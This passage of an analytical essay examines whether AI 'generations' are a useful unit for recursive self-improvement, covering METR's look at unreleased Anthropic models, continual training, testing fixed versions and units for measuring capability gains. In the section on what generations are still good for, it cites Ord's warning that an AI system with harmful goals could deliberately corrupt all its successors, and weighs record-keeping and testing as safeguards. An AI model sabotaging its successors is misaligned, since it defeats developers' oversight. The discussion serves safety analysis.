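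Unreleased models give a better view of the feedback loop. According to The Indian Express, METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models from the past six months, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs finished in July, August–September and September–October 2026, respectively. Model 4 therefore finished one to four months after Model 2, an average of two weeks to two months between successive models.

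This is much shorter than a cycle of one to two years, but the models weren't necessarily three generations in the sense of Chalmers's argument. Companies can train several models in parallel, and a training run may start from an existing base model. We also can't tell from the dates which model helped to build which. Having unreleased models isn't new for a company either, since METR's list includes one from 2022. METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is more informative than these intervals because it measures how much the models improved.

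### A model that never finishes training

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a model called Agent-2 that never finishes training. Its developer updates it every day, using data that the previous day's version generated. Agent-2 could count as one generation that lasts for years or as 365 generations a year. If it improved by 30 ECI points a year, each daily version would be about 0.08 points better than the last, a difference far too small for any benchmark to detect.

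Some products already work a little like this. In 2025, the coding company Cursor described training its autocomplete model on users' reactions and releasing new versions several times a day. Autocomplete suits this approach because users provide constant feedback by accepting or rejecting suggestions within seconds. Feedback on a month-long research project would arrive far more slowly.

The leading AI companies still release their general-purpose models as fixed versions, often with a system card for each. They continue to train existing base models between releases, so development is closer to continuous than it looks from the releases. But this is still quite far from the scenario in *AI 2027*, where the model that does the research changes every day.

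Continual training also can't deliver every kind of improvement. A developer can train an existing model on better data or new practice tasks, but a new architecture often requires starting again. No amount of further training would have turned an LSTM into a transformer, for example. A laboratory might therefore update its models daily and retrain from scratch only when the architecture had improved enough to justify the cost.

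An intelligence explosion doesn't need distinct generations. In Forethought's model of sudden automation, one system keeps training while its research makes that training more efficient, and progress still accelerates. The important delay is the time between making a discovery and using it to improve the systems doing the research. This might be an hour for a better prompt and three months for a new architecture. Ord's results about generation time apply to this delay.

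### What generations are still good for

Generations remain useful for tracing which systems helped to build which. Ord warns that a single AI system with harmful goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors. To investigate that, a company would need to know which systems had written a model's training code, generated its data or judged its answers. It would have to keep records of particular versions, even those that lasted only a day.

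The records would look more like a family tree than a chain. People and several older models may work on one new model, which may then help improve the older ones. Good's series, in which one machine designs the next, leaves out most of these connections.

Separate versions also make testing easier. A tester can examine a fixed model, repeat the experiment and compare the result with the next version's. If the model changes every day, a result may no longer apply by the time the tester publishes it. This is already a problem with fixed models. During METR's 11 weeks of work at Anthropic, Model 4 finished training, and Model 3 may have too.

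But a new version doesn't always justify a full set of tests. A rule that required full testing for every new model name would apply to the one-point step from Opus 4.7 to 4.8, and it could miss a model that gained 30 points over a year of continual training under the same name. Requiring full testing after every 5-point gain would avoid both problems, provided the company ran a quick test often enough to notice the gain. Ord mentions limits on monthly capability gains and pauses at set capability levels as possible responses to recursive self-improvement, and neither requires defining a generation.

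The size of the gain in each public release still matters to people outside the company. If a 30-point gain is spread over six releases, society can learn from the problems of the first before the last arrives. A single release removes that chance, even if the company's research progressed at the same rate.

### Better units for measuring progress

*Against the singularity hypothesis* observes that a claim about accelerating growth must specify which quantity is growing. The number of model generations is a poor choice because companies can change it by renaming products or releasing them more often. The table compares three alternatives, using the example of a company that had been gaining 15 ECI points a year and then gains 28 in one year.

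| Unit | Size of the gain | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI points | 28 | Comparing models | Depends on the choice of benchmarks |
| Doublings of effective compute | 6.2 | Modelling the feedback loop | Depends on the assumed link between compute and capability |
| Years of former progress | 1.9 | Explaining the change in pace | Depends on the earlier period chosen |

Doublings of effective compute connect most directly to the equations for an intelligence explosion, but the conversion is uncertain. With the lower slope of 4.5 considered earlier, the same gain would be 9 doublings.

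Measuring gains in years of former progress is easy to understand and avoids this problem, since the slope cancels out when we compare one rate on the ECI with another. However, the result can change a lot with the baseline. A gain of 28 points is 1.9 years of progress at the public frontier's recent rate, but 3.5 years at its rate of 8 points a year before April 2024. Counting back along the record from October 2025 gives 2.2 years, because the last few points counted come from the slower period.

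The choice made little difference to METR's headline result. Comparing rates and counting back along the record both showed about two years' worth of progress in the past year. In the second method, METR found that the past year's progress equalled that of October 2023 to October 2025, in a passage quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

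Small differences in benchmark scores can also look large when converted into time. The title of the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* refers to the gain from Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, but the text puts that gain at half a year. At 15 points a year, eight months is 10 points and half a year is 7.5. The 2.5-point difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in Gemini 3 Pro's score.

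Different capability measures can also give different estimates of how much progress has accelerated. The ECI's growth rate nearly doubled in April 2024, but Epoch AI puts the acceleration in METR's time horizons at 40% and dates it to October. One year at the new pace equalled 1.9 years at the old pace on the ECI, but 1.4 years on time horizons. A claim that AI made "two years of progress in one" is therefore incomplete without the measure used and the earlier period it is compared with.
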